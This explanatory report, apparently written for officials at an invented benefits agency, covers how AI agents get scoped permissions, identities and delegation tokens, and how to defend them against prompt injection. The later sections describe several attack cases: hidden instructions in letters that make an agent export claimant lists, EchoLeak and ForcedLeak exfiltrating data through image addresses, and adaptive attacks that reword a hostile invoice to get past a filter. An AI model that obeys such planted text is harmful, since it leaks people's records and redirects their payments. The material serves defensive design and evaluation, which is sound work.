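PAuth, a system from Sharma and colleagues, limits an agent's permissions to the calls its task requires. The user signs a plain-language task, and the agent passes it to every service involved. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program, and fixed software then extracts the exact call the service should expect, including its values. Services also sign the results they return so that the next service can check where a figure came from. In one test, a man who has moved house asks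 his bank to update his address, change his rent payment and refund $10 that a friend has just sent him. He doesn't give the friend's account number, so the agent has to look it up. The bank will send exactly $10, and only to the account that the friend's payment came from.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 634 calls that changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition, and it stopped all of them. Of 100 legitimate tasks in their original wording, 71 ran without PAuth asking the user a question. It asked about the other 29 because they left out a detail or pointed to one in another document. After the researchers reworded those 29, all 100 ran. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 a task, and each service has to pay for its own. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service reads the whole task. If a woman asks an agent to give her new address to the benefits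 agency and her bank because she has left her husband, both learn the reason.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that focuses on which permissions sub-agents inherit. It is for agents that write software, but the idea also applies to agents that use APIs. Before an agent opens any file, a model predicts what the job will need from only the user's request and the file names. The system checks that prediction and fixes it as the upper limit on permissions. Each sub-agent then gets a smaller permission within that limit. For example, the sub-agent that runs tests can't edit the program, and the one that edits it has a separate permission to do so. Bouras and colleagues planted hostile instructions in five small projects and compared four arrangements, with 75 runs of each.

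| Arrangement | Planted action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One permission per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of banned actions barely helped, because the planted actions looked like ordinary work. Agencies therefore have good reason to list what an agent may do and refuse everything else. Most of the improvement came from giving each agent its own permission. The shared permission had to include editing because the repair required it, so the agent that read the hostile text could edit too.

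CapScope's seven failed repairs show how permission limits can wrongly block work. In two, the predicted ceiling was too narrow to let the editing agent edit. In two more, the testing agent found the right correction, but it never reached an agent with permission to make it. The last three had working repairs but ran out of time. Part of the extra time came from agents that kept trying after a refusal. These results come from one model and five small programs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

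A blocked task would take a benefits agency more work to resolve than these tests suggest. MiniScope and PAuth ask a user who is at a screen, but a claimant who sent a letter isn't there to answer, so the question has to go to a caseworker or back to her by post. If letters were incomplete as often as PAuth's original tasks, 348 a day would need a person's attention, which is 58 hours of work at ten minutes each. Real letters could be clearer or much worse, and the agency can find out by running the matching program on last month's post.

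### When the request is vague or hostile

When permissions are derived from the text of a task, vague wording can make them too broad. Given the request "sort out my claim", a model could reasonably infer that it needs to read and change the user's payment history and contact details. PAuth avoids this by assuming that the task is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully before signing, and it asks the user for any value the wording leaves open. A system that guessed generously instead would ask fewer questions but grant wider permissions.

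Choosing the right permission is difficult even when the task is clear. Xu gave six leading models 1,708 choices between permissions that were sufficient for a task, some larger than necessary. The models almost always avoided a permission that contained a smaller sufficient one. But in 22% of choices, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and the number of services reached.

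Hostile text does more harm, because it can shape the permission before any check. For this reason, CapScope derives its permission ceiling before reading untrusted files, but three attacks still succeeded. All three came through a file of instructions for agents, the kind of document an agent has most reason to trust. Some permissions were still wider than the subtask needed, and hostile text still influenced how one agent described a subtask to the next, which could bring an attacker's request within the sub-agent's permission.

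The benefits agency can't copy CapScope's order of events, because the claimant's letter is both the request and the suspect text, whereas a software developer's request is trustworthy and only the files are suspect. If a model derived the permission from the letter, a line asking the agency to "check my sister's claim too" could add a second claimant to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that helps decide what to do from the authority to do it. Under that distinction, the letter may supply a claim number and an address but not an operation.

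*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) builds on a similar principle. In its system, IntentCap, a model can propose a short-lived permission, but a fixed checker examines the proposal before anything happens, and no single source of text can define the whole permission. The agency could use a simple version in which officials write a handful of forms like the one above, the model suggests which form fits a letter, and ordinary software fills in the blanks from the agency's records. A hostile letter can then trigger, at most, the widest form on the list, so the list shouldn't include one for bank accounts.

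### Permissions that outlive the task

Permissions tend to grow after launch, usually for sensible reasons. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. The team later adds write permission so that the agent can fix the problems it finds, but nobody redesigns the role. At the benefits agency, a manager might add payment history in March so that the agent can answer letters about a missed payment. By December a different team handles those letters, and the agent can still read everyone's payments. Access to separate systems can also let an agent work out information that no one approved it to have. For example, an agent that can read addresses in one system and appointment times in another can work out when a claimant will be away from home.

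Granting access only when the agent needs it doesn't prevent leftover permissions. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, an agent that collected permissions one by one and kept them had just as many left over as an agent that held all the necessary ones from the start. They then let a small language model choose the actions in a simulated mailbox, where it had to read a message, draft a reply, send it once approved, and archive it. After the approved message went out, a delivery receipt arrived with a request to send a second message to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, but in none of the three where it expired after its first use. The legitimate work still finished in those three runs. The test covered only one small model and one workflow, but it's clear enough that the expired permission stopped the second message, because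 the agent tried to send it under both arrangements.

MiniScope has the same weakness if impatient users always choose "always allow". It calculates the smallest addition needed for each new task but does not reconsider permissions that the user has already granted permanently. These users answer a few questions at first and none later, because the agent then has every permission it has ever asked for. The connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined go further and request a predefined set of permissions once, when the user first links the account.

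If software checks an agent's permission only at start-up, the result can be out of date within hours. Suppose an agent starts at nine with permission to read contact details, and at eleven a caseworker marks one claimant as in danger from a relative. If the application relies on the nine o'clock check, the agent can still read that claimant's address until it restarts. Microsoft recommends that every system re-check the agent's role and scope on each call. Queued work also needs a new check before the record system applies it, because a claimant may phone to withdraw her letter after the agent has prepared the change.

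An agent can also change after it is authorised. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an authorisation still holds once the agent's model, memory or task is different. A supplier's update could replace the model that the agency tested while the token remains valid. Requiring approval at every step would catch this but exhaust the staff. It is more practical to make permissions lapse when something they depended on changes, and to require a named official to renew them.

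Researchers have given little attention to how permissions should end. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 72 dealt with authority. There are many ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to withdraw it as circumstances change or let it lapse with age. Short-lived tokens help less than their expiry times suggest if the agent can renew them on its own. HL7's specification, for example, has a scope that lets an app keep obtaining new tokens after the user has gone offline. The letters agent's 15-minute limit is effective only if each new permission requires a new open case.

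## Proving who the agent is and whom it acts for

The narrow permission for case 8841 lists "letters agent" as its holder. That only helps if the record system can verify that the program presenting the permission is the letters agent. Many teams skip this step and give the agent somebody else's login.

### What a borrowed login hides

Suppose an agency's developers, rushing to get an agent working, let it sign in as Dana, a caseworker. The record system logs 1,200 address changes in a day under her name. If one is wrong, the log can't show whether Dana, the agent, or a stranger with her password made it. Dana can deny her own changes as easily as ones she never made. The log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough to show who did something even if that person denies it.

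The agent also gets every permission Dana has, and the agency can't cut the agent off without locking Dana out of her work account. An alarm that sounds when a caseworker opens an unusual number of files becomes useless, because Dana's account now sets it off every morning.

An agent using a citizen's password causes more trouble, because the agency may not know that an agent is involved. If a claimant gives her password to an assistant, it can do whatever the website lets her do, including changing her bank account. If it sends her payments to a thief, the agency's records will show that she did it herself. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, says that handing credentials to agents is already common and warns that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from a human.

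An API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request, has a similar defect. Anyone who obtains the key can call the API, so the key doesn't prove who is calling. NIST points out that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### An identity for the agency's own agent

The agency can begin with a register of approved agents. The entry for the letters agent gives it a unique identifier and lists its task, its model and version, the operations it may use, and the official who answers for it. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reports that the cyber agencies' joint guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity. It also quotes a commentator, Surace, as saying that every agent should have a human owner. The agency's token service then issues tokens only to agents on the register.

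A register entry only names the agent's application, so the application needs a way to prove that the name is its own when it connects. It can use a certificate, a file in which an authority the agency trusts vouches that a public key belongs to a particular program. The program keeps the matching private key secret. To prove it has that key, it signs a fresh piece of data, and the agency checks the signature with the public key.

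With mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present a certificate, whereas on most websites only the site does. The record system proves that it is genuine, so a fake one can't collect tokens, and the application proves that it runs the letters agent.

Something has to issue certificates to the right programs and renew them before they expire. SPIFFE and SPIRE, two of the tools NIST is considering for agents, do this. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that checks a program before issuing it one. A third, SCIM, is a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems, so that a retired agent doesn't keep a forgotten account in one of them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes all three.

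Certificates can also protect tokens. Anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. To prevent this, the token service can write a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into the token, and the record system checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate on the connection. A thief who copies the token from a log then can't use it without the agent's private key. A method called DPoP gives similar protection without certificates by having the sender sign a proof with its own key for each request.

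Short token lifetimes limit the damage if these protections fail. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September 2026. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) lists issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including for API access, among the subjects the guidelines cover.

Specialists disagree about whether existing identity standards are enough for agents. *Back to the Future* treats them as the foundation. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls traditional identity systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of short-lived, interdependent agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among filings to NIST that the agency's digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents.

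Existing tools cover much of what the letters agent needs, because one agency controls the agent, the token service and the record system. The sceptics have a stronger case when authority passes between organisations. South (2025), lead editor of an OpenID Foundation white paper, similarly distinguishes today's agents, which organisations can secure with available resources, from more autonomous systems, where problems of delegated authority remain unresolved.

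None of this shows whether an agent is behaving properly. The certificate identifies the software around the model. If an attacker takes control of the model through instructions in a letter it reads, the agent still connects with the same valid certificate.

### A token that names the caseworker and the agent

If the agent has its own identity, a dishonest caseworker can hide by working through it, because the log then shows only "letters agent". The record system therefore needs both the caseworker's name and the agent's. OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange, standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693.

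Suppose Dana opens case 8841 and asks the agent to change the address:

1. Dana signs in, and her sign-in produces a token that shows who she is.
2. The agent's application sends the token service two tokens: Dana's, called the subject token, and the agent's own, called the actor token. It also states which operations it wants and on which system.
3. The token service checks both tokens, the agent's register entry and Dana's right to handle the case. If everything is in order, it issues a third token.
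4. The application presents the third token to the record system, which checks the signature, the fields and the certificate before it changes anything.

The third token might contain these fields, with the time in ordinary form for readability:

```
iss:    tokens.agency.example          issuer: the token service
sub:    dana                           subject: whose authority this is
act:    { sub: letters-agent }         actor: who is using it
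aud:    records-api                    audience: the system it is for
scope:  address:read address:change    permitted operations
case:   8841                           a field the agency adds itself
cnf:    fingerprint of certificate     ties the token to the agent's key
exp:    10:15                          expiry, 15 minutes after issue
```

Now a log entry can show that the letters agent changed the address on Dana's authority. The token service should grant only permissions that both Dana and the agent have. If Dana may change bank accounts but the agent may not, the token leaves out that permission. The same rule prevents Dana from using the agent to open a protected record that she may not open herself. The agency has to program this rule into its token service, because RFC 8693 leaves such policy to whoever runs the service.

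The standard also permits what it calls impersonation, in which the new token has Dana in the "sub" field and no "act" field. The cryptography is better than with a borrowed login, but the record system still can't distinguish the agent from Dana. An auditor who hears that a project "uses token exchange" should therefore ask to see a token and look for the "act" field.

Most of the 1,200 letters arrive with no caseworker at a screen. An accurate token for these cases lists the letters agent as the subject and has no separate actor. A developer might put the claimant's name in the subject field because the agent is acting on her letter, but that would be false. She never signed in, and the agency knows only that somebody posted a letter in her name. An investigator can use the case number to find the letter and the register to find the responsible official.

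This is also why better tokens can't help the agency catch the forged letter that got through the narrow permission in the previous section. Every program involved is genuine, and only the letter is false. The agency has to get evidence from the claimant herself, for example by writing to her old address before it acts, or by calling a phone number it had before the letter came. Notices are cheap enough to send for every change, but calls take staff time, so the agency could reserve them for the 60 letters that also ask for a new bank account.

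### When one agent passes authority to another

Suppose the letters agent reads the post and hands each change to a second agent that only updates addresses. The token service can record the handover by putting one actor inside another:

```
sub:  dana
act:  { sub: address-agent,
        act: { sub: letters-agent } }
```

The outer name identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner name identifies the agent that passed the task on. Both agents use Dana's authority. This record is called a delegation chain. RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its access decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the agency has just suspended the letters agent, the record system won't refuse a token merely because it lists that agent as an earlier actor. The token service has to stop issuing such tokens and cancel those already in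 use.

A list of names doesn't narrow the permission, either. The token service can issue a narrower token at each handover, but the agents must contact it every time. Birgisson and colleagues introduced an older kind of token, the macaroon, in 2014. Any holder can narrow a macaroon alone by adding restrictions, called caveats, that later holders can't remove.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, usually HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The token service starts with a secret key K, and each code becomes the key for the next line:

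```
c0 = HMAC(K,  "token 5513, change address")
c1 = HMAC(c0, "only case 8841")
c2 = HMAC(c1, "only before 10:15")
```

Suppose the letters agent receives the first two lines and the code c1. It adds the time limit, computes c2, and gives the address agent all three lines and c2, but not c1. The address agent could use c2 to add another restriction, but it couldn't delete the time limit, because it would need c1 and can't derive it from c2. The record system uses K to repeat the calculation when it receives the token. It accepts the request only if the last code it computes matches the token's and every caveat is true.

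Any system that can check a macaroon in this way holds the secret key K, so it can also create new ones. That is tolerable inside one agency, but if the agency's tokens also have to work at a local council, the council could issue tokens in the agency's name. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so the council can check tokens without being able to create them.

Neither format requires an agent to narrow its authority before passing it on. A thief can use a copied token unless one of its caveats ties it to the rightful holder's key.

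### Testing the pieces against a hijacked agent

In *Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) judge these methods by whether they would still work if an attacker controlled every word the model produced. They work for VotalAI, a company that sells software for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding existing products inadequate.

They consider four attacks. An attacker might trick an agent into misusing authority it properly holds, replay a stolen token from another machine, get a hijacked agent to obtain extra permissions, or take over a sub-agent that has more access than its task needs. From these they derive eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person and must shrink at each handover. Each token must belong to one program and expire soon after it is issued. The system must replace its keys regularly, spread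 revocations promptly, and keep a log that exposes tampering. Software outside the model must make every access decision.

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a setup meant to represent common practice, in which all the agents shared one broad token and the model decided what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which is unsurprising because the design had no outside check. They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools.

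| Product | How they examined it | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model | None of 8 |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None of 8 |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None of 8 |
| MCP | Read the authorisation rules of July 2026 | 1 fully, 5 partly |

None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so a developer who uses one has to add the controls. MCP does better because its rules build on OAuth. They limit each token to one server, so a token for the address system won't work at the payments system. However, they don't narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent. Some of MCP's marks are debatable, because one table in the paper gives it partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation, while another gives it none for either.

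Systems in use can fall well short of MCP's rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Its researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

The paper also compares nine existing standards and token formats with the eight requirements, and none meets all eight. Token exchange records who delegated authority, macaroons and Biscuit narrow that authority, and SPIFFE ties it to a program and replaces the keys. There is no standard way to do all of this together at each handover.

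To show that such a recipe can work, the two researchers wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At every handover it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks every call without consulting the model. The broker blocked all four attacks. It also blocked 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or delegating another agent's token, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Across 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a bearer token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, a tiny fraction of a model's response time.

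Most of these results follow from the design. A broker that enforces a list of one or two actions will permit only those actions, and random tokens should fail any sound signature check. The tests didn't use a live model, the broker wasn't connected to any of the toolkits, and its code isn't public. The findings about the toolkits are more useful to an official, because a developer can confirm them by inspecting the same versions.

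In one further test, as the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity was able to use its stolen token. The arrangement therefore depends on how carefully the agency guards private keys and checks a program before certifying it. Even a perfect broker, like any limit on permissions, would not stop a tricked agent from recording the wrong address for case 8841.

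### What a citizen's agent would have to prove

Now suppose the claimant doesn't write a letter. She tells an assistant on her phone to report the move, and the assistant contacts the agency. The agency didn't choose this agent, test it or enter it in the register. Before it changes anything, it needs to establish four things:

- Who the citizen is. She should sign in to the agency herself, so that her password never passes through the assistant.
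- That she agrees to this act. "Manage my benefits" is too vague. The agency's own page should show the exact change, such as "Change my address to 9 Mill Lane, once, today", and she should approve it there.
- Which agent is asking. A key on her phone or a certificate from the assistant's supplier can tie the permission to one piece of software.
- That she can withdraw. The agency should list every assistant with access to her record and let her cancel any of them, including by phone if she has lost the device.

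The user has to approve the new address on the agency's page because a hijacked assistant could show her one address and send the agency another. For the same reason, the agency can't rely on the assistant's assurance that she agreed. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a request include details like the new address.

Parts of this already exist, for example in Medicare's Blue Button, although its apps only read records. The agent's identity is the least developed of the four. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, is in the early phases of exploring credentials that tie agents to their users.

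The safe method also has to be convenient. If approving an assistant takes ten minutes and sharing a password takes ten seconds, many people will share the password. Some assistants can ask users for more information partway through a task, which MCP calls elicitation. A careless or hostile assistant could use this feature to ask for the password. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a claimant can't easily tell whether her assistant follows them.

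All four proofs can also be genuine when someone has been coerced into consenting. A violent partner who controls a woman's phone could install an assistant on it, stand beside her while she signs in and tell her what to approve. Benefits agencies face the same problem when a "helper" phones on a claimant's behalf, and they will still need staff who can notice signs of coercion.

### How accountants, carers and attorneys act for others

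Public bodies already let one person act for another, and their arrangements deal with most of the same questions. This table compares three existing arrangements with a proposal (last row) for the invented agency.

| Who acts | How the authority begins | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant (US federal tax, Form 2848) | The taxpayer signs a form naming the representative | The taxes and years on the form | The taxpayer revokes it or the representative withdraws |
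| Carer as benefits appointee (UK) | The benefits department approves the carer because the claimant can't manage her own affairs | The claimant's dealings over her benefits | The department ends it or the carer steps down |
| Attorney (lasting power of attorney, England and Wales) | A person signs while she has mental capacity, and a public office registers the document | Money and property, or health and care, within any limits she sets | She cancels it while she has capacity, or a court ends it |
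| AI assistant | The claimant approves a request on the agency's page | The one change shown | She cancels it or it expires |

The accountant is the closest model for an assistant. She has her own credentials, her authority covers stated matters, and her client can end it. But public bodies trust human representatives partly because they can be penalised. An accountant may lose the right to practise, an appointee may have to repay money that the department overpaid, and a court can remove a dishonest attorney. Software can't suffer these penalties, so if governments want an equivalent, they will have to register the company that supplies the assistant and hold that company to conditions.

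Ordinary authority to act for someone generally lapses when that person loses the mental capacity to make their own decisions. A lasting power of attorney continues after that point, so the law requires it to be registered and requires the attorney to act in the person's best interests. An assistant with permanent permission would also keep acting. If a claimant set one up at 70 and developed dementia at 75, the agency would still receive valid requests in her name. Permissions for assistants should therefore expire, and once the claimant can't renew them, a human appointee or attorney should decide what happens next.

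A carer acting for a claimant may also use an assistant. The token then needs three names: the claimant as the subject, the carer's assistant as the current actor, and the carer nested inside that entry as the earlier actor. If the token named only the claimant, it would hide the two parties who made the request. Even with all three names, the token doesn't show whether the carer was entitled to use an assistant. Someone with power of attorney generally can't delegate their decisions, and it could easily be disputed whether an assistant only filled in the form or decided what to put on it.

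### How far governments have got

Officials who run large public services say they aren't ready for citizens' agents. In September 2026 Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which delivers the country's benefits, told a conference that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", particularly for citizens. He expects somebody to solve the problem. Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, thinks people will eventually ask a personal agent to complete their tax return, but said government services are "a long way" from accepting one. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports both statements. Thorpe also called agents inside an organisation "a lot easier" in some ways, but wondered who would be responsible for them and whether they belong on the organisation chart.

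In August 2025, the UK government announced plans for optional AI agents that could fill in forms and book appointments (*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*). A national rollout could begin in late 2027 if every earlier stage succeeds. Ministers invited AI companies to help build a prototype over six to twelve months, starting with jobs and skills. Later, an agent might help someone move house, for example by updating their digital driving licence and registering them with a new doctor. The plan reached the pilot stage in January 2026 with the GOV.UK assistant.

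Under the British plan, the government will own the agent, so it can register the agent and connect it to the government's own sign-in system, as Ukraine does with the assistant inside Diia. This avoids the hardest part of the identity problem, which is deciding whether to trust an assistant that a claimant found in an app store.

The US federal government doesn't yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, as intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST began work on common methods in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval. They limited the first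 project to agents inside organisations, where there is more control, and left outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) The centre still has to draft a project description before it produces the practice guide it has promised, which will include examples built in its laboratories. Meanwhile, it is publishing blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. An agency that wants to admit citizens' assistants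 next year can't count on having a finished American guide to follow.

### Who bears the loss?

At the conference, Thorpe also asked what responsibility the government has if a citizen sets up an agent without adequate safeguards and something goes wrong. Suppose the invented agency did let outside assistants change the bank account a claimant is paid into. A claimant's assistant reads a hostile web page and, as a result, sends the agency a stranger's account number. Her next payment goes into that account. The thief can't be found, so the loss falls on the claimant, the assistant's supplier or the agency.

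The argument for making the claimant bear the loss is that she chose the assistant and gave it authority. The law usually binds people to what their human representatives do within their authority. But she can't inspect the assistant's software, and she may need the payment for rent and food. The supplier can correct the fault for every user and spread the cost among them, though its terms of service may try to exclude such losses. The agency decided which operations to open to outside agents and could have excluded bank accounts. Yet if it had to pay for every mistake by software it doesn't control, it would have good reason to refuse all assistants, and claimants would return to sharing passwords.

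Better identity records would at least narrow the argument. Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct a failure and distinguish "human intent and agent execution", as Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports. In the stolen payment case, the agency's approval page is the best evidence of intent:

| What the records show | Where the fault probably lies |
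|---|---|
| The page showed the stranger's account and the claimant approved it | Disputed: she missed it, the assistant supplied it, and the agency may have displayed it badly |
| She approved her own account, but the assistant sent a different number and the agency accepted it | The assistant made the error, and the agency failed to compare the two |
| She had cancelled the assistant's permission before the change | The agency, for acting on a permission that had ended |
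| The assistant used her password, so there is no separate approval | Nobody can tell whether she or the assistant made the change |

Even a complete record only shows what happened. A legislature or a court still has to decide who pays for a loss, and a claimant without income can't wait for that decision. Until it is made, an agency that admits outside agents could promise to replace a missing payment first and seek the money from the agent's supplier afterwards. If the agency can't afford that promise, it has a good reason to deny outside agents access to bank accounts.

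## Preventing hostile text from directing the agent

In the case of the stolen payment, the claimant's assistant went wrong because it read a hostile web page. The benefits agency's own agent has the same weakness, and the agency can't protect it by choosing what it reads, because the agency has to accept letters, uploads and emails from anyone who may have a claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can aim ordinary phishing emails at an agent that monitors an inbox.

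Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The person who sends the hostile text may be innocent. A claimant might attach a tenancy agreement from her landlord without seeing a line in white type that the agency's software will read.

Hostile text can also come from the agency's own records. If a caseworker pasted a letter into a claim's notes last year, a lookup returns that text to the agent alongside data it has good reason to trust. Surapani and colleagues give an email inbox as another example of a system that needs protection but can also be a source of attacks.

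### From one letter to an exported list

Suppose the agency had given its agent all six operations. A stranger sends a letter about a change of address and adds a passage meant to make the agent export the list of claimants. The attempt has to get through seven steps, and the agency can stop it at any of them:

1. Software turns the letter or upload into text. If it reads only what is visible on the page, it leaves out white type and hidden comments. A filter can also look for passages that resemble instructions.
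2. The application puts the text into the model's context. It can mark the text as data, or send it to a separate model that has no access to the API.
3. The model takes the passage for an instruction and requests "export a list". Training makes this less likely, and so does leaving the operation out of the tool descriptions.
4. The application receives the request. A policy check can refuse it, because an address change never needs an export.
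5. The application attaches a token. If the token's scope excludes exports, the record system refuses the request even when the policy check has failed.
6. The record system produces the list. A limit on the number of records per call or per day reduces what it contains.
7. The list has to reach the stranger. None of the six operations sends anything out of the agency, so the data would have to leave in a reply that the agent drafts, or in a web address that a caseworker's screen loads automatically. The agency can restrict replies to fixed templates and block outside addresses.

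Filtering, marking and training all depend on recognising the hostile passage, and an attacker can keep rewording it until these defences fail. Rewording doesn't help against the policy check, the token and the limits on replies, because they don't depend on the letter's wording.

### Three flaws in agents with access to records

Security researchers disclosed three flaws of this kind in 2025. Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and files. Noma Security found ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce fixed the flaw before the US Internal Revenue Service began rolling out Agentforce that November. General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on a sample Supabase database connected to a coding assistant. None involved a public body's records, but the hostile text arrived by email, web form and support ticket, much as it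 would at a benefits agency.

| Flaw | Access the agent held | Data at risk | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | One worker's emails, chats and files | Anything Copilot could retrieve for her | An outsider's email shared a context with private files, and her browser loaded images automatically | Microsoft changed its own servers and said the flaw had affected no customers |
| ForcedLeak | Customer records held in Salesforce | Contact details and sales information | Text from a public form reached an agent that could search records, and an expired web address was still on the trusted list | Salesforce took back the address and limited agents to approved ones |
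| Supabase demonstration | Every table in the database | Secret keys for other services | The assistant's key bypassed the database's access rules, and it could also write to tickets | Supabase recommended read-only access and put warnings around query results |

In each case, the attacker used an agent to get data he couldn't read himself. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak put the data into the address of an image, so that loading the image sent the data to the attacker. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant copied the keys into the support ticket, where the customer who had opened it could read them. Tight limits on where an agent may write or send data would have stopped all three. Supabase's warnings are a weaker defense because they work only if the model follows them.

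Researchers found these flaws by looking for them, so the cases show what was possible and not how often it happens.

### How researchers measure resistance

Most published figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that gives an agent 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or using a bank's website, and combines them with hostile text to make 629 security cases. Researchers report both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refused every task would be safe from attacks but useless.

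Early results did not hold up against new attacks. In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, wrote new attacks for AgentDojo. The best of them hijacked an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the best attack already available. That model is long out of date, but researchers keep finding the same gap between familiar and new attacks.

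*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new attacks. An AI model writes a hostile passage, and the software inserts it into material the target agent will read, then counts how often the agent obeys. The model uses the scores to infer possible reasons why earlier attempts failed and writes another passage, for six rounds. It has no access to the agent or its defences. A fraudster writing to a benefits agency is in much the same position, because he can count the payments that reach his account but can't see what stopped the others.

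### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model what not to obey. The agency can put markers around each letter and instruct the model to ignore any commands between them, a method called spotlighting. It can also repeat the original task each time the agent receives new text. *NOMOS* (2026) compares these methods over 288 attacks from AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 36.5% with spotlighting and to 31.9% with the repeated task, with almost no drop in completed tasks. Neither method limits what the agent can do, so an attack still succeeds if the model follows its commands.

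Newer models follow written rules better, though not reliably. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations that tempted it to break an organisation's policy. The model made forbidden calls in 98.5% of them when it hadn't seen the policy and in 14.77% when the policy was in its prompt. A separate model, trained to check each call, reduced the figure to 8.22%. The agency should put its rules in the prompt, but it shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to prevent an export.

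### Filters

A content filter scans each incoming letter before the agent reads it and removes text that looks like an instruction. In controlled tests reported in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents followed planted instructions in 90% of runs without a filter and in about half of runs with one, a 44% reduction. The filter also added nearly 54 minutes to the tests because the agents kept retrying when text was missing.

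Purpose-built filters do much better against familiar attacks. Ma and colleagues tested one called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a model that already resisted more than 90% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. PIGuard stopped the rest, but 8.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, because such filters also delete text the agent needs.

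One of their examples shows how rewording defeats a filter. A user asks an agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. When the attacker writes the alteration as a command to the agent, PIGuard deletes it together with most of the bill, and the agent finds nothing to pay. The reworded version contains no command and looks like an ordinary invoice whose payment details have changed, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker. A filter that blocked every message announcing new payment details would be useless to a benefits agency that gets 60 genuine letters of this kind a day.

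### Models trained to resist

Suppliers also train models to give outside text less authority, and newer models resist attacks far better on average. With no other defence, adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, in 52.4% of the AgentDojo cases that Ma and colleagues used. The figure was 8.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This protection is built into the model, so the agency gets it without a separate filter that can block legitimate tasks.

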